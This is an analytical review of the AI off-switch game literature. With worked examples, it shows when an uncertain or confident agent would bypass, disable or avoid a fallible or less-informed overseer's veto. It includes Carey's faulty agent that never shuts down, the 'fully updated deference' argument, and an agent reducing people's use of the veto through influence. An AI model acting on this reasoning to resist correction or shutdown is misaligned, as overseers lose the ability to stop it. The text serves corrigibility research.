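If the agent is certain what the action is worth, it learns nothing from the overseer's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show, in a corollary to their first theorem, that waiting for the overseer is then optimal only if she is rational. Even then Δ is zero, so the agent has no positive reason not to disable its off switch.

The published formula for this case, equation 4 in the paper, has its two conditions swapped. The correct form is

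- Δ = −U(1 − π(U)) if U is positive;
- Δ = Uπ(U) if U is zero or negative.

Suppose the plant agent is certain that raising the pressure is worth +10, and the supervisor allows such steps 99% of the time. Acting is worth 10 and waiting is worth 9.9, so Δ is −0.1, which matches the correct form. The printed version gives +9.9 and would make waiting attractive for almost any overseer, which contradicts the corollary. The lead author's dissertation, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021), has the conditions the right way round. The paper's proof of the second theorem makes the same swap in an explanatory sentence, but the theorem is correct.

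A conventional agent takes its reward function as given, so it is in the same position as the agent that is certain about its reward. Unless people are perfectly rational, it has a reason to disable its off switch. It has this reason even without a survival instinct because, as Russell has put it, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think bypassing the human is sometimes acceptable. In their toddler example, they think it would be irresponsible for the self-driving car to show the child "a big red off switch", since the car has little doubt about what it should do.

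As an invented example, suppose the car believes that driving on is worth 10, with a standard deviation of 2. A perfectly rational passenger would raise the expected value by only about one ten-millionth, because the car thinks stopping is very unlikely to be better. A toddler who presses the button at random would lower it by 5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the argument concerns the passenger's reasoning, so it would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

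The argument can apply to competent adults too. The lead author told Filan that a self-driving car should not wait for a driver who is not paying attention. While she works out what is happening, her decisions may be worse than the car's best guess. Her noise level therefore depends on the moment as well as the person. In both examples, the car is right to go ahead only if its confidence in its own driving is justified. A car that has not detected that its brakes are failing will bypass the passenger just as readily.

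### How many mistakes the agent will accept

A noisily rational overseer becomes more reliable as the stakes rise, but a real person may not, for example because she is tired or has too little time. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, mention stock trades that take milliseconds, too fast for a person to review. They consider both the noisily rational policy and the normal belief unrealistic in many cases, and solve the game for any belief and any pattern of mistakes. They argue that any irrationality amounts to some probability of picking the worse option, because the overseer has only two.

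Their result depends only on how likely the good and bad cases are, how large they are on average, and how often the overseer decides correctly in each. (In the printed theorem, the loss term contains the probability that she is right about a bad action, where it should contain the probability that she is wrong. The proof has the correct version.)

The simplest case is an overseer who is wrong with the same probability e whether the action is good or bad. She lets through a share 1 − e of the expected gain G and a share e of the expected loss L, so waiting is worth (1 − e)G − eL. The agent compares this with both alternatives:

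- waiting beats acting at once, worth G − L, if e is below L/(G + L);
- waiting beats switching off, worth 0, if e is below G/(G + L).

The agent therefore defers only if

e < min(G, L)/(G + L).

This limit is at most one half. In the plant, with G = 8 and L = 4, it is 4/12, or one third. In the following table, the payoffs stay at +10 and −20 while the probability of harm varies.

| Believed chance of harm | Value of the best alternative to waiting | Δ with a perfect overseer | Highest error rate at which the agent waits |
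|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 (switch off) | 5 | 33% |
| 33.3% | 0 (either) | 6.7 | 50% |
| 20% | 4 (act) | 4 | 33% |
| 5% | 8.5 (act) | 1 | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.7 (act) | 0.2 | 2.0% |
| 0.1% | 9.97 (act) | 0.02 | 0.2% |

When harm is unlikely, the limit on the supervisor's error rate is about twice the believed chance of harm, because the bad outcome is twice as large as the good one. For the agent to keep waiting, the supervisor has to make mistakes almost as rarely as the agent expects its plans to cause harm.

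We can also see this from how a veto would change the agent's beliefs. With these payoffs, the agent prefers to leave the pressure alone only if it thinks the chance of harm is above one third. A veto from a supervisor who is wrong 2% of the time multiplies the odds of harm by 0.98/0.02, or 49. If the agent's initial estimate was 1%, the veto raises it to about 33%, roughly the threshold for changing its mind. A veto from a supervisor who is wrong 10% of the time would raise it to only about 8%. The agent would still want to raise the pressure, so it does not give the supervisor the chance to stop it.

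Deferring to a supervisor differs from learning from her because the agent has to obey her veto. Suppose the chance of harm is 20%, as in the original example, and the supervisor is wrong 40% of the time. After a veto, the agent would put the chance of harm at about 27% and would still expect to gain 1.8 by going ahead. If it could hear her opinion and then decide for itself, listening would not lower its expected payoff. But because it must obey, waiting is worth 3.2, less than the 4 it expects from acting at once.

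Mistakes may also occur in communication. Neth considers a noisy line on which Rob sometimes hears "no" when Alice said "yes", or the reverse. When Rob is 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel, G is 40.5 and L is 0.5, so the limit is 1.2%. If Rob mishears more than about one answer in 80, it should book without asking, even if Alice never makes a mistake.

By the agent's own figures, bypassing a fallible overseer is the better choice. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 decisions, each with a 1% chance of harm, and the overseer is wrong 10% of the time. Each harmful step loses 20 points and each good step gains 10. On average, she would block nine of the ten harmful steps, which saves 180 points, but she would also block 99 of the 990 good steps, which loses 990. An agent that cares about the total will therefore bypass her, even though she would have prevented most of the harm.

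The result depends heavily on how bad the agent thinks the harm would be. If the harm from a bad step were 500 instead of 20, L would be 5 and the limit would return to about one third. The agent would then wait for this supervisor, because she would prevent far more harm by blocking nine bad steps than she would lose in benefit by blocking 99 good ones. An agent that underestimates the harm from an explosion will therefore underestimate how useful a fallible supervisor is.

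### The price of added uncertainty

Uncertainty makes an agent more willing to defer, so a designer might be tempted to build in more of it than the evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a modified version of the game, where a designer builds an agent for customers with varying preferences. Each customer gives the agent a noisy indication of what she wants, and the designer can make the agent more uncertain by having it treat these indications as less reliable than they are.

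The agent's incentive to defer rose with its uncertainty. The agent produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and adding more uncertainty to strengthen the incentive reduced that value. The loss was greater when the agent had more actions to choose from, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that human oversight is probably harder to maintain when an agent faces more complex decisions. An overconfident agent is hard to correct, while an underconfident one gets little done. An agent with no idea what people want cannot tell which action to propose.

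In the plant example, suppose the chance of harm is 1% and the supervisor is wrong 10% of the time. An agent with accurate beliefs acts at once, which is worth 9.7. To make it wait, the designer programs it to believe that the chance of harm is 20%. The agent then calculates an incentive to defer of 2.8 and leaves every decision to the supervisor. But the real value of waiting is 8.9, so the designer loses 0.8 per decision, or about 8%, mostly because the supervisor blocks good steps by mistake. If the designer made the agent believe that the chance of harm was 85%, the highest error rate it would accept would fall to 8%, below the supervisor's 10%. The agent would no longer trust her approvals, so it would switch itself off without proposing anything, and the value would drop to zero.

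With a perfect overseer, raising the agent's estimate to 20% would not reduce the expected payoff in this example, because waiting for her is the best choice under either belief. How much the added uncertainty reduces the payoff therefore depends on how competent the overseer is. A designer who can make her more reliable may not need to add uncertainty. If her error rate fell from 10% to 1%, the true value of waiting would be 9.8, slightly more than that of acting at once, and an agent with accurate beliefs would defer to her.

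## Overseers who err systematically and agents that misjudge them

The simplest overseer in the last section made mistakes equally often on good and bad actions, and the agent knew how often. Many real supervisors make one kind of mistake more often than the other. A supervisor whose managers would blame her for an explosion, but not for lost output, will probably veto too much. One who gets hundreds of requests a day may allow nearly all of them. The agent treats these two supervisors very differently, and it may also misjudge which one it has.

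### Vetoing too much and allowing too much

Let e₁ be the probability that the overseer vetoes a good action, and e₂ the probability that she allows a bad one. As before, G is the expected gain from the good cases and L the expected loss from the bad ones. She lets through a share 1 − e₁ of the gain and a share e₂ of the loss, so waiting for her is worth (1 − e₁)G − e₂L. Subtracting the value of the best alternative, max(G − L, 0), gives

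Δ = min(G, L) − (e₁G + e₂L).

The first term is the value a perfect overseer would add, and the second is the value lost through this overseer's mistakes. The agent defers only if e₁G + e₂L is less than min(G, L). In the chemical plant, G is 8, L is 4, and acting at once is worth 4.

| Supervisor | e₁ | e₂ | Value of waiting | Δ | Chance of harm if the agent waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 0 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 0% |
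| Vetoes every bad step and 60% of good ones | 0.6 | 0 | 3.2 | −0.8 | 0% |
| Vetoes everything | 1 | 0 | 0 | −4 | 0% |
| Allows every good step and 90% of bad ones | 0 | 0.9 | 4.4 | 0.4 | 18% |
| Allows everything | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 20% |

A supervisor who vetoes everything would stop every harmful step, but also every useful one. The agent therefore bypasses her, which raises the chance of harm from zero to 20%. It does wait for a supervisor who misses nine out of ten harmful steps, because waiting for her has no downside and occasionally helps.

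If acting at once is better than switching off, the agent waits only if the overseer is more than G/L times as likely to veto a bad action as a good one. In the plant, G/L is 2. If the chance of harm were 1%, G would be 9.9 and L would be 0.2, so G/L would be about 50. The agent would then bypass even a supervisor who vetoed every harmful step if she also vetoed more than about 2% of the good ones.

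An agent that doubts its own plan has the opposite problem. With a 50% chance of harm, G is 5 and L is 10, so without an overseer the agent would switch itself off. It would now wait for the supervisor who vetoes 60% of good steps, with a Δ of 2. But it would switch itself off rather than ask the one who allows 90% of bad steps, because her approval is too weak a sign that a step is good. A confident agent therefore bypasses overcautious people, even when its confidence is misplaced and they would have stopped it.

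These calculations assume that the overseer is no more likely to err on a large gain than on a small one. Suppose a good step is equally likely to be worth 1 or 19, and she vetoes it only when it is worth 1. She is wrong about half of the good steps but loses only 5% of the gain. If she instead vetoes only the steps worth 19, perhaps because they look unfamiliar, she loses 95%. When errors depend on size like this, e₁ should be the share of the gain she loses, and e₂ the share of the loss she lets through. The published theorem of Wängberg and colleagues uses plain error rates, so it is exact only when errors don't depend on size in this way.

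### Overseers who do worse than chance

If e₁ + e₂ is greater than 1, the overseer is more likely to veto a good action than a bad one, and the agent has no reason to wait, whatever it believes about the action. Both G and L are at least min(G, L), so e₁G + e₂L is at least (e₁ + e₂) × min(G, L). This is more than min(G, L) as long as the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad. The result matches the negative average slope case in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' second theorem, but it holds for any belief, not just a normally distributed one.

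Suppose the supervisor misreads a display and gets 80% of her decisions wrong. Waiting for her is worth 0.2 × 8 − 0.8 × 4 = −1.6. A veto from her is evidence that the step is good, so an agent that could do the opposite of what she said would earn 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 4 = 5.6, more than it earns by acting alone. In the off-switch game, the agent has to obey her, so it can't use this evidence.

Wängberg and colleagues model human error with an overseer who is rational with some probability and otherwise "anti-rational", meaning that she picks whichever option is worse for her. They treat the anti-rational overseer as a rational player whose utility function has the wrong sign, which lets them use ordinary game theory. Chance first decides whether the action is good or bad and whether the overseer is rational, and the probability that she is rational may differ between good and bad actions. The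 agent wants the same thing as a rational overseer but plays a zero-sum game against an anti-rational one, in which anything she gains the agent loses.

The model also covers a supervisor who decides by tossing a coin, who counts as rational half the time and anti-rational the other half. For a single decision, calling the supervisor anti-rational doesn't affect the result, because only the probability of each choice matters. The distinction would matter over many decisions if anti-rationality were a lasting trait. An agent that could see the outcomes would soon notice that such a supervisor was always wrong, whereas a coin-tosser's mistakes would form no pattern. The corollary that compares acting with waiting has a misprint, and as printed it would never favour acting at once. The correct condition for acting is e₁G > (1 − e₂)L.

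### Learning from the overseer's choices

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that a human who minimises her own utility is an artificial assumption, and that Wängberg and colleagues' agent never learns what she wants. In their version, the human first sends the agent a message listing her choices between pairs of options. The agent estimates her utility function from these choices, then compares a new option with the status quo and either implements the new option, keeps the status quo or lets her decide.

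The human in this model is "bounded-rational", meaning that she tries to choose well but has limited time or cannot tell similar options apart. She adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to the utility of each option and picks the one that then looks better. The same noise affects both her message and her final decision. In this setting, deferring to a perfect human is again provably never worse than the alternatives, and an agent with no uncertainty should never defer to a fallible one. If the human is fallible and the agent is uncertain, whether it should defer depends on the specific values, so uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient for deferring to her.

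Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers should not estimate human utility with a model that gives only a single best guess, as a standard neural network does. They tested this in 1,000 simulations with randomly drawn utility functions, in each of which the agent received 30 noisy choices as the message. The agent with a single best guess never deferred. Three agents that used different approximations to represent their uncertainty sometimes deferred, and they made similar decisions. All the agents had the correct prior and the right kind of noise, but Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that a shared, correct prior is unlikely in real applications.

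A second version of the human makes no random errors, but reports that she can't tell two options apart if they differ by less than σ. The conclusions are much the same, so they don't depend on her choosing at random. Adding a penalty for communication does change them. An agent with no uncertainty then never defers, even to a perfect human, and an uncertain agent defers to her only if the expected benefit is at least as large as the penalty. Benavoli and colleagues advise people who want to keep their supervisory role not to penalise the agent for asking.

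### Forced choices between incomparable options

A supervisor can also look unreliable because of the question the agent asks her. Benavoli and colleagues discuss this in a December 2025 follow-up, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. People often care about several things and have no fixed rate for trading one against another. If they have to choose, they may weigh those things a little differently each time.

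Suppose a higher pressure would bring 10 points of extra output but do 8 points of harm to the plant's neighbours through noise. The supervisor gives output an average weight of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and gives the neighbours the remaining weight. On average the step is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = +1 to her, yet she vetoes it about 29% of the time, whenever the weight on output falls below 0.44. If the step brought 10 points of output and 8 points of benefit to the neighbours, she would practically never veto it. Her decisions therefore seem most random where her values conflict. An agent that is certain of the average value of +1 expects only about 0.71 from waiting for her decision, so it bypasses her, although she has made no mistake by her own standards.

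Benavoli and colleagues propose letting the human answer that the options are incomparable. The agent then keeps a separate utility for each thing she cares about, and one choice beats another only if it is better overall on every count. They prove that no alternative then beats deferring to a rational human. But this does not rule out acting at once in the example, where acting gives +10 and −8, deferring to a rational supervisor who leaves the pressure alone gives 0 and 0, and neither result beats the other. The agent holds back only because Benavoli and colleagues also have it take no action when it cannot compare its options.

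They point out that developers usually collect preference data for language models by making people pick one of two answers. They think this adds false noise to the data.

### When the agent has the wrong error rate

The agent's choice depends on the error rate it *believes* the supervisor has, but the result depends on her actual error rate. In the plant, if she is equally likely to misjudge good and bad steps, the agent waits when it believes she is wrong less than a third of the time. The table shows what happens if the agent confuses a careful supervisor, who is wrong 5% of the time, with one who decides by coin toss.

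| Believed error rate | Actual error rate | What the agent does | Value it gets | Value of the other choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | waits | 2 | 4 |
| 50% | 5% | acts at once | 4 | 7.4 |

In the first row, the agent expects 7.4 from waiting and gets 2. But the coin still stops half of the harmful steps, so the chance of harm is 10% instead of 20%. Most of the loss comes from useful steps that never happen. In the second row, the agent gives up 3.4 points, and the chance of harm stays at 20%, though the supervisor would have reduced it to 1%.

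An agent's mistake about the supervisor's error rate matters only if it puts the agent on the wrong side of the limit. An agent that believes the careful supervisor is wrong 30% of the time still waits for her and still gets 7.4.

The balance changes when the agent is confident, for example when it puts the chance of harm at 1%. It then loses 4.85 points by wrongly waiting for the coin-tosser, but only 0.2 by wrongly bypassing a perfect supervisor. An agent that is unsure about the supervisor and maximizes expected value will therefore tend to bypass her. A designer who worries that the agent has underestimated the harm would want it to favour waiting.

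The agent would find it hard to correct its estimate from experience. After a veto the pressure stays where it is, so nobody finds out whether the step would have been good. The supervisor's record can show how many harmful steps she let through, but not how many useful ones she blocked. The agent in the off-switch game has no reward signal, so it doesn't learn even how the allowed steps turned out and has to judge her competence from her behaviour.

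### Why behaviour does not reveal competence

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone is not enough to infer what an irrational person wants. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a "planner", which turns what she wants into what she does and contains all her biases and limitations. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour.

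Suppose the supervisor allows higher pressure by day and vetoes it at night. At least three explanations fit:

- she dislikes high pressure at night and chooses accordingly;
- she likes it at night, dislikes it by day, and always picks the option she likes less;
- she doesn't care about the pressure and simply follows a habit.

All three predict the same decisions in every situation, so watching her for longer doesn't help. The problem remains even when the observer already knows exactly what she would do in every state, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume.

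Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, fails here too. The second explanation is the first with two signs reversed, so it is about equally simple. The third is close to the simplest possible, because it contains little more than a description of her behaviour, which every explanation must reproduce. The explanation that people would find reasonable is probably more complex, since it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. In experiments, for example, irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of a person's social security number influenced how much the person would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this greater complexity only informally, but they prove their results about the other explanations, assuming a reasonable programming language for measuring simplicity.

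Without any assumption about the planner, every reward function is consistent with what the observer has seen. Whatever policy the agent adopts, its regret against the best policy is at least half of the largest regret possible for at least one of these reward functions.

The agent therefore needs assumptions it cannot get from observation, for example that people mostly choose what they prefer. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and think people must share many of them, because people often agree about when someone is being irrational. In the off-switch game, the designer makes such an assumption by telling the agent how the overseer's decisions depend on U. *The Veto Variable* accordingly describes one such premise, that vetoes are informative, as an engineering commitment.

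### Agents that may disobey an order

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) make such an assumption and study its consequences, including what happens when it is wrong. In their model, a human orders the agent to take a particular action at every step, and the agent decides whether to obey. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, which in a plant might be output, energy use and wear on the equipment. The human is noisily rational and knows the weights, and the agent has to infer the weights from her orders.

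This agent can disobey the order, so if its model of the human is correct, listening can't hurt it. Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible agent never does worse on average than one that always obeys. The two behave identically only if the human is perfectly rational. As the agent learns the weights, it comes to obey only the orders that are the best choice. With a less rational human, it eventually gains more by disobeying, but that gain takes longer to reach because her orders are poorer evidence of what she wants.

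The theoretically best agent combines a prior belief about the weights with the evidence from the orders. Milli and colleagues also consider a simpler agent, which acts on the weights that make the orders so far most likely. This simpler agent obeys the first order unless no weights could make that order the best choice, so no other agent that acts on an estimate of the weights is more obedient at that point. The theoretically best agent might disregard even the first order if that order conflicts with its prior.

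The simpler agent also ranks actions the same way even if it misjudges how noisy the human is. If it thinks she is twice as noisy as she is, it estimates weights that are all twice as large. The theoretically best agent lacks this protection, because its belief about her noise determines how much her orders count relative to its prior. The theorem covers only mistakes about the amount of noise, and does not apply to someone whose errors follow a different pattern. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people are not truly noisily rational.

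### Missing features and wrong signs

It is more serious for the agent to be mistaken about what the human could care about. Suppose its model of the plant leaves out the noise that disturbs the neighbours. If the supervisor orders a lower pressure every evening to reduce that noise, the agent can explain her orders only as repeated slips or a general dislike of output. She then appears to the agent to err systematically, even though her judgment is sound.

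Milli and colleagues simulated agents that misjudged which features a human cared about, using ten possible actions and a human who cared about ten features. An agent whose model lacked some of these features obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. An agent whose model had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than one that always obeyed. They therefore recommend giving the agent too many features rather than too few.

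They also propose a test for missing features. The agent obeys every order for an initial period, and for each order it works out whether it would have obeyed if that order had been the first. An agent with the right features should find that it nearly always would have. If the agent often would not have obeyed, the orders do not fit any preferences it can represent, and it should keep obeying permanently. In the simulations, an initial period of ten orders was enough to improve the results of agents with missing features, and it did not make agents with the right features do worse afterwards.

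Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes an error that this test would miss. (In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, the framework behind the off-switch game, an agent helps a human whose reward function it does not know.) The agent confuses a better action with a worse one and performs the worse one whenever it means to perform either. Because the human always seems to it to order the same action, it predicts the orders perfectly and passes the test. From then on it always performs the worse action, so if the better action is shutting down, it will never shut down.

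In Carey's main example, the agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the human wants. In 10% of cases, a programming error has reversed a sign, and the agent believes the risky action's possible values are 2 and 54. The agent may still be quite uncertain about her preferences, but it doesn't consider that the risky action could be worth −50. It therefore prefers the risky action whatever she wants, and no order from her can change its mind. In 5% of cases, the agent has the error and the risky action is really worth −50, which brings the expected result down to about −1 even if the human always gives the best order.

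Adding a shutdown order does not help if the agent decides for itself whether to follow it. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the order, the human can achieve an expected result of 0.9. But if the faulty agent can bypass the state in which people can shut it down, it will. Carey recommends a small, separate shutdown module that programmers can verify and that would work even if much of the rest of the system were wrong. The agent would also need a reason not to remove or avoid the module.

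In their December follow-up, Benavoli and colleagues suggest giving the shutdown instruction strict priority, so that no amount of success at a task can outweigh it. The agent's opinion of the overseer then no longer affects whether it obeys. This assumes that people are not mistaken about whether they want a shutdown. Benavoli and colleagues consider that reasonable because the instruction is so simple, but a self-driving car built this way would stop in traffic if a toddler pressed the switch. They also leave out the passage of time, and note that an agent might accept a loss now to interfere with the button later.

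### Neth's objections and the replies

Neth takes examples like these to show that uncertainty about human preferences cannot *guarantee* deference. One of Neth's two objections is that the conditions of Good's theorem may fail, so that the agent does not value learning. These conditions can also fail for an agent that uses ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones, and designers may well want such an agent where evidence is scarce.

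The other objection is that the agent may not expect to learn what people actually want. A better connection would stop Rob from mishearing Alice over a noisy line, but it would not help if Alice lies, deceives herself or misleads Rob for strategic reasons. However rare misleading answers are, an agent that is confident enough in its plan will go ahead without asking. Designers could try to build an agent that ignores the possibility of misleading answers, but it would have a poor model of people and do badly at tasks such as playing Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and often deceive one another.

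Milli and colleagues argue that an agent should sometimes bypass an unreliable human, and Neth accepts this if the agent's initial beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers would not have to write down human preferences correctly, and specifying the right initial beliefs about those preferences is presumably just as hard. Neth borrows an example from Russell in which an agent has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the agent is fairly sure that people would accept this and doubts that their answer would be reliable, it may go ahead without asking. Even if it defers in almost every other case, one irreversible exception could cause a catastrophe.

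Benavoli and colleagues respond to several criticisms of this kind in their follow-up. Exact updating is intractable, but in their simulations approximate updating worked better than ignoring uncertainty. They include human error in the model from the start. They also prove that a human has no reason to lie to an agent that is trying to maximise her utility, although they expect that deception could arise with several people and several agents. They agree that whether an agent will update its beliefs properly at all is an open problem.

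These replies show that an uncertain agent can defer to a fallible human, which Neth does not deny. They do not restore the guarantee that it will, because under Benavoli and colleagues' own theorem, whether it defers depends on the particular numbers.

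## An overseer who knows less than the agent

The overseers in the last two sections made mistakes because they were noisy, biased or tired. An overseer who reasons perfectly can still be wrong if the agent has seen something she hasn't. The original off-switch game rules this out, because its overseer knows everything the agent knows as well as her own preferences. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and find that an agent may bypass even a perfectly rational overseer. The proofs are in a longer version of the paper, *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024).

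### The partially observable game

The game starts with a randomly chosen state of the world. The agent and the overseer each observe something about it, possibly not all of it. They then have the same moves as in the original game. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on the state and on whether the action goes ahead. Waiting itself does not reduce the payoff, and both players know the rules and the probabilities. Garber and colleagues look for the pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest expected payoff.

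In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The agent has a piece of code that works either on the old version ("legacy" code) or on the new one ("modern" code), and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth the following:

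| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the user has to decide from the version alone. On version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she vetoes it. On version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = +2, so she allows it. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The agent can do better if it runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The user still vetoes the code on version 1.0 and allows it on version 2.0. The expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, and no other pair of policies does as well. If the agent and the user could pool what they know, the expected payoff would be 2.

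When the code is legacy, the user would veto the proposal on version 1.0, where it works, and allow it on version 2.0, where it fails. Although her reasoning is flawless, she is wrong every time, like the anti-rational overseer in Wängberg and colleagues' model. She is right every time when the code is modern. The incentive to defer, Δ, is therefore −1.5 for legacy code and +2.5 for modern code. How well she judges a proposal depends on which proposal it is, and only the agent can tell the two cases apart.

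### Between the two extremes

If the overseer knows everything relevant that the agent knows, the agent can always wait without loss, even if she doesn't know the whole state. In the opposite case, her observation adds nothing to the agent's, and the agent never needs to wait. The original off-switch game belongs to the first case, because the overseer knows her own preferences and the agent has no private information. A far more capable agent is closer to the second case, especially if it has also learned her preferences.

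It would be natural to expect the agent to wait more often as the overseer's knowledge grows relative to its own. Garber and colleagues show that this can fail. In a variant of the file example, there are three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user sees only the first digit of the version number, she allows the code to run on 2.0 and vetoes it on 1.0 and 1.1, where running it loses 0.75 on average. The agent's best policy is always to wait, which gives an expected payoff of 1.

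If the overseer sees the full version number, she vetoes only on 1.0. This helps with code B, which she now lets run on version 1.1. But she blocks code A on 1.0, where it would help, and allows it on 1.1, where it does harm. The agent now runs code A without asking and waits only with code B, so it waits half as often even though the overseer knows more. The expected payoff rises to 1.33.

Making the agent less informed can also make it wait for the human less often. In another example, a programming assistant decides whether to fix the bugs in a user's code, and only the user knows whether she is a novice or an expert. An assistant that can tell whether the code has few, some or many bugs waits for her unless there are many. One that cannot distinguish "some" from "many" waits only when there are few, which is a third of the time instead of two thirds.

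In these examples, the agent also informs the user by waiting. When it waits in the first file example, the user can infer that the code is modern. If the agent can first report its whole observation, it can always wait. With only a few possible messages, however, it may wait less than with none. Garber and colleagues construct a game in which the agent can be in one of three situations, two of them rare. Without messages, it always waits. With two possible messages, it tells the overseer which of the rare situations it is in, and acts alone in the common one. The rare situations can be made as rare as one likes, so the agent can go from always waiting to almost never waiting. (With the printed payoffs, always waiting does equally well, but slightly raising one payoff breaks the tie.) Limiting what the *overseer* can say may also reduce waiting. In another game, the agent waits 40% of the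 time if she can first send it one of two messages, and 20% of the time if she can't.

These results do not require the overseer to infer anything from the agent's behaviour. The two file examples have the same outcome if she ignores the agent's choice to wait, which may be more realistic. Garber and colleagues cite experiments in which people who could not coordinate beforehand reasoned only a step or two ahead about each other. In one example, giving such an overseer more information lowers the expected payoff from 1/2 to 1/3, so an agent that maximises the payoff would prefer to keep her less informed.

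Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise outside constructed examples. They also explain why a designer might worry even about an agent that bypasses people only when doing so maximises the shared payoff. The agent relies on a model to decide when to bypass people, and the payoff in that model may not capture everything they care about.

### A confident agent and a tiny error rate

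The overseer's remaining advantage is that she knows what she wants, but this advantage shrinks as the agent learns. Suppose the agent's belief about the action's value U is a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The agent can also observe U in other ways, such as through her past choices, and each observation has an independent error with standard deviation 1. If the agent's best estimate stays at 1, its uncertainty σ shrinks as follows. The last column applies the earlier limit for an overseer who is equally likely to misjudge good and bad actions.

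| Observations | σ | Δ with a rational overseer | Highest error rate at which the agent waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.083 | 7.1% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.0042 | 0.42% |
| 8 | 0.33 | 0.00013 | 1 in 7,900 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 0.0000018 | 1 in 560,000 |

After 15 observations, the agent would bypass an overseer who makes one mistake in 100,000 decisions. Her judgment has not worsened, and at the start she would have been far more reliable than necessary.

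Almost all of this limit comes from the overseer blocking good actions. Even if she blocked every harmful action, the agent would bypass her unless she blocked fewer than one in 560,000 good ones.

### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, has raised this as a general objection to making agents safe through uncertainty about human preferences, and calls it "fully updated deference". Such an agent is supposed to let people switch it off because they know something about its goal that it doesn't. But its uncertainty also gives it a reason to study people until it knows what they know. Once it has learned all it can, it learns nothing from a veto and has no further reason to defer. In Garber and colleagues' game, this corresponds to an overseer who no longer has any private information.

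MIRI directed the objection at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Stuart Russell's organisation at Berkeley. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. This AI is trying to satisfy human preferences but is uncertain only about the colour. It might well ask people which colour they like, but their answer would not lead it to reconsider the paperclips.

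Defenders of the approach accept that the agent will eventually stop deferring, but they don't consider this a fault. They expect it to defer while it has something to learn and to stop when deferring would only do harm. They argue that if the agent has learned what people want and someone is about to stop it by mistake, it serves people better by carrying on, just as loving parents don't do everything a toddler demands in a tantrum.

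This reply is correct if the agent's beliefs are correct. But an agent with a faulty model can become just as confident, and just as quickly. In Carey's example above, a reversed sign left an agent preferring a risky action whatever the human ordered. An agent has an incentive to obey a shutdown order only if, by its own model, the order carries information about which actions are valuable. Because of the error, the order carried no such information for this agent. Carey therefore recommends a separate shutdown module.

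Even a small chance of such an error can make waiting the better policy. If the overseer is wrong once in 10,000 decisions and the model of the agent that has made 15 observations is right, the agent loses about 0.0001 per decision by waiting for her. But suppose that in some cases the model leaves out something people care about, and the action is actually worth −5. Her veto then avoids a loss of 5, if she is as reliable in these cases as in the others. Waiting is therefore better if the model is wrong in this way more than about once in 50,000 decisions. The agent cannot make this comparison itself, because its model doesn't include the possibility of such an error.

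An agent may also know exactly what people want and still make mistakes in pursuing it. *The Veto Variable* therefore calls an agent's goal settled only if the agent expects that an override would neither give it evidence about the goal nor correct its errors. An agent that has fully learned the supervisor's preferences but doubts its own engineering still has a reason to let her check its plans. She would need to be able to find flaws in those plans, even if she couldn't draw up such plans herself.

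If the goal is settled, a concern for human welfare does not protect the veto. According to the same paper, this concern gives the agent a reason not to harm people, but the agent can still, without harming anyone, make them less likely ever to use the veto. For example, it could influence them or make itself indispensable.

### Measuring an overseer's mistakes

An overseer's skill at the agent's task does not show how often they will misjudge a more capable agent, so this has to be measured. Some evidence comes from experiments that use a language model as the overseer. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, cite a 2024 study in which weak language models judged the work of stronger ones. The method worked in some settings but failed when the gap in capability became too large.

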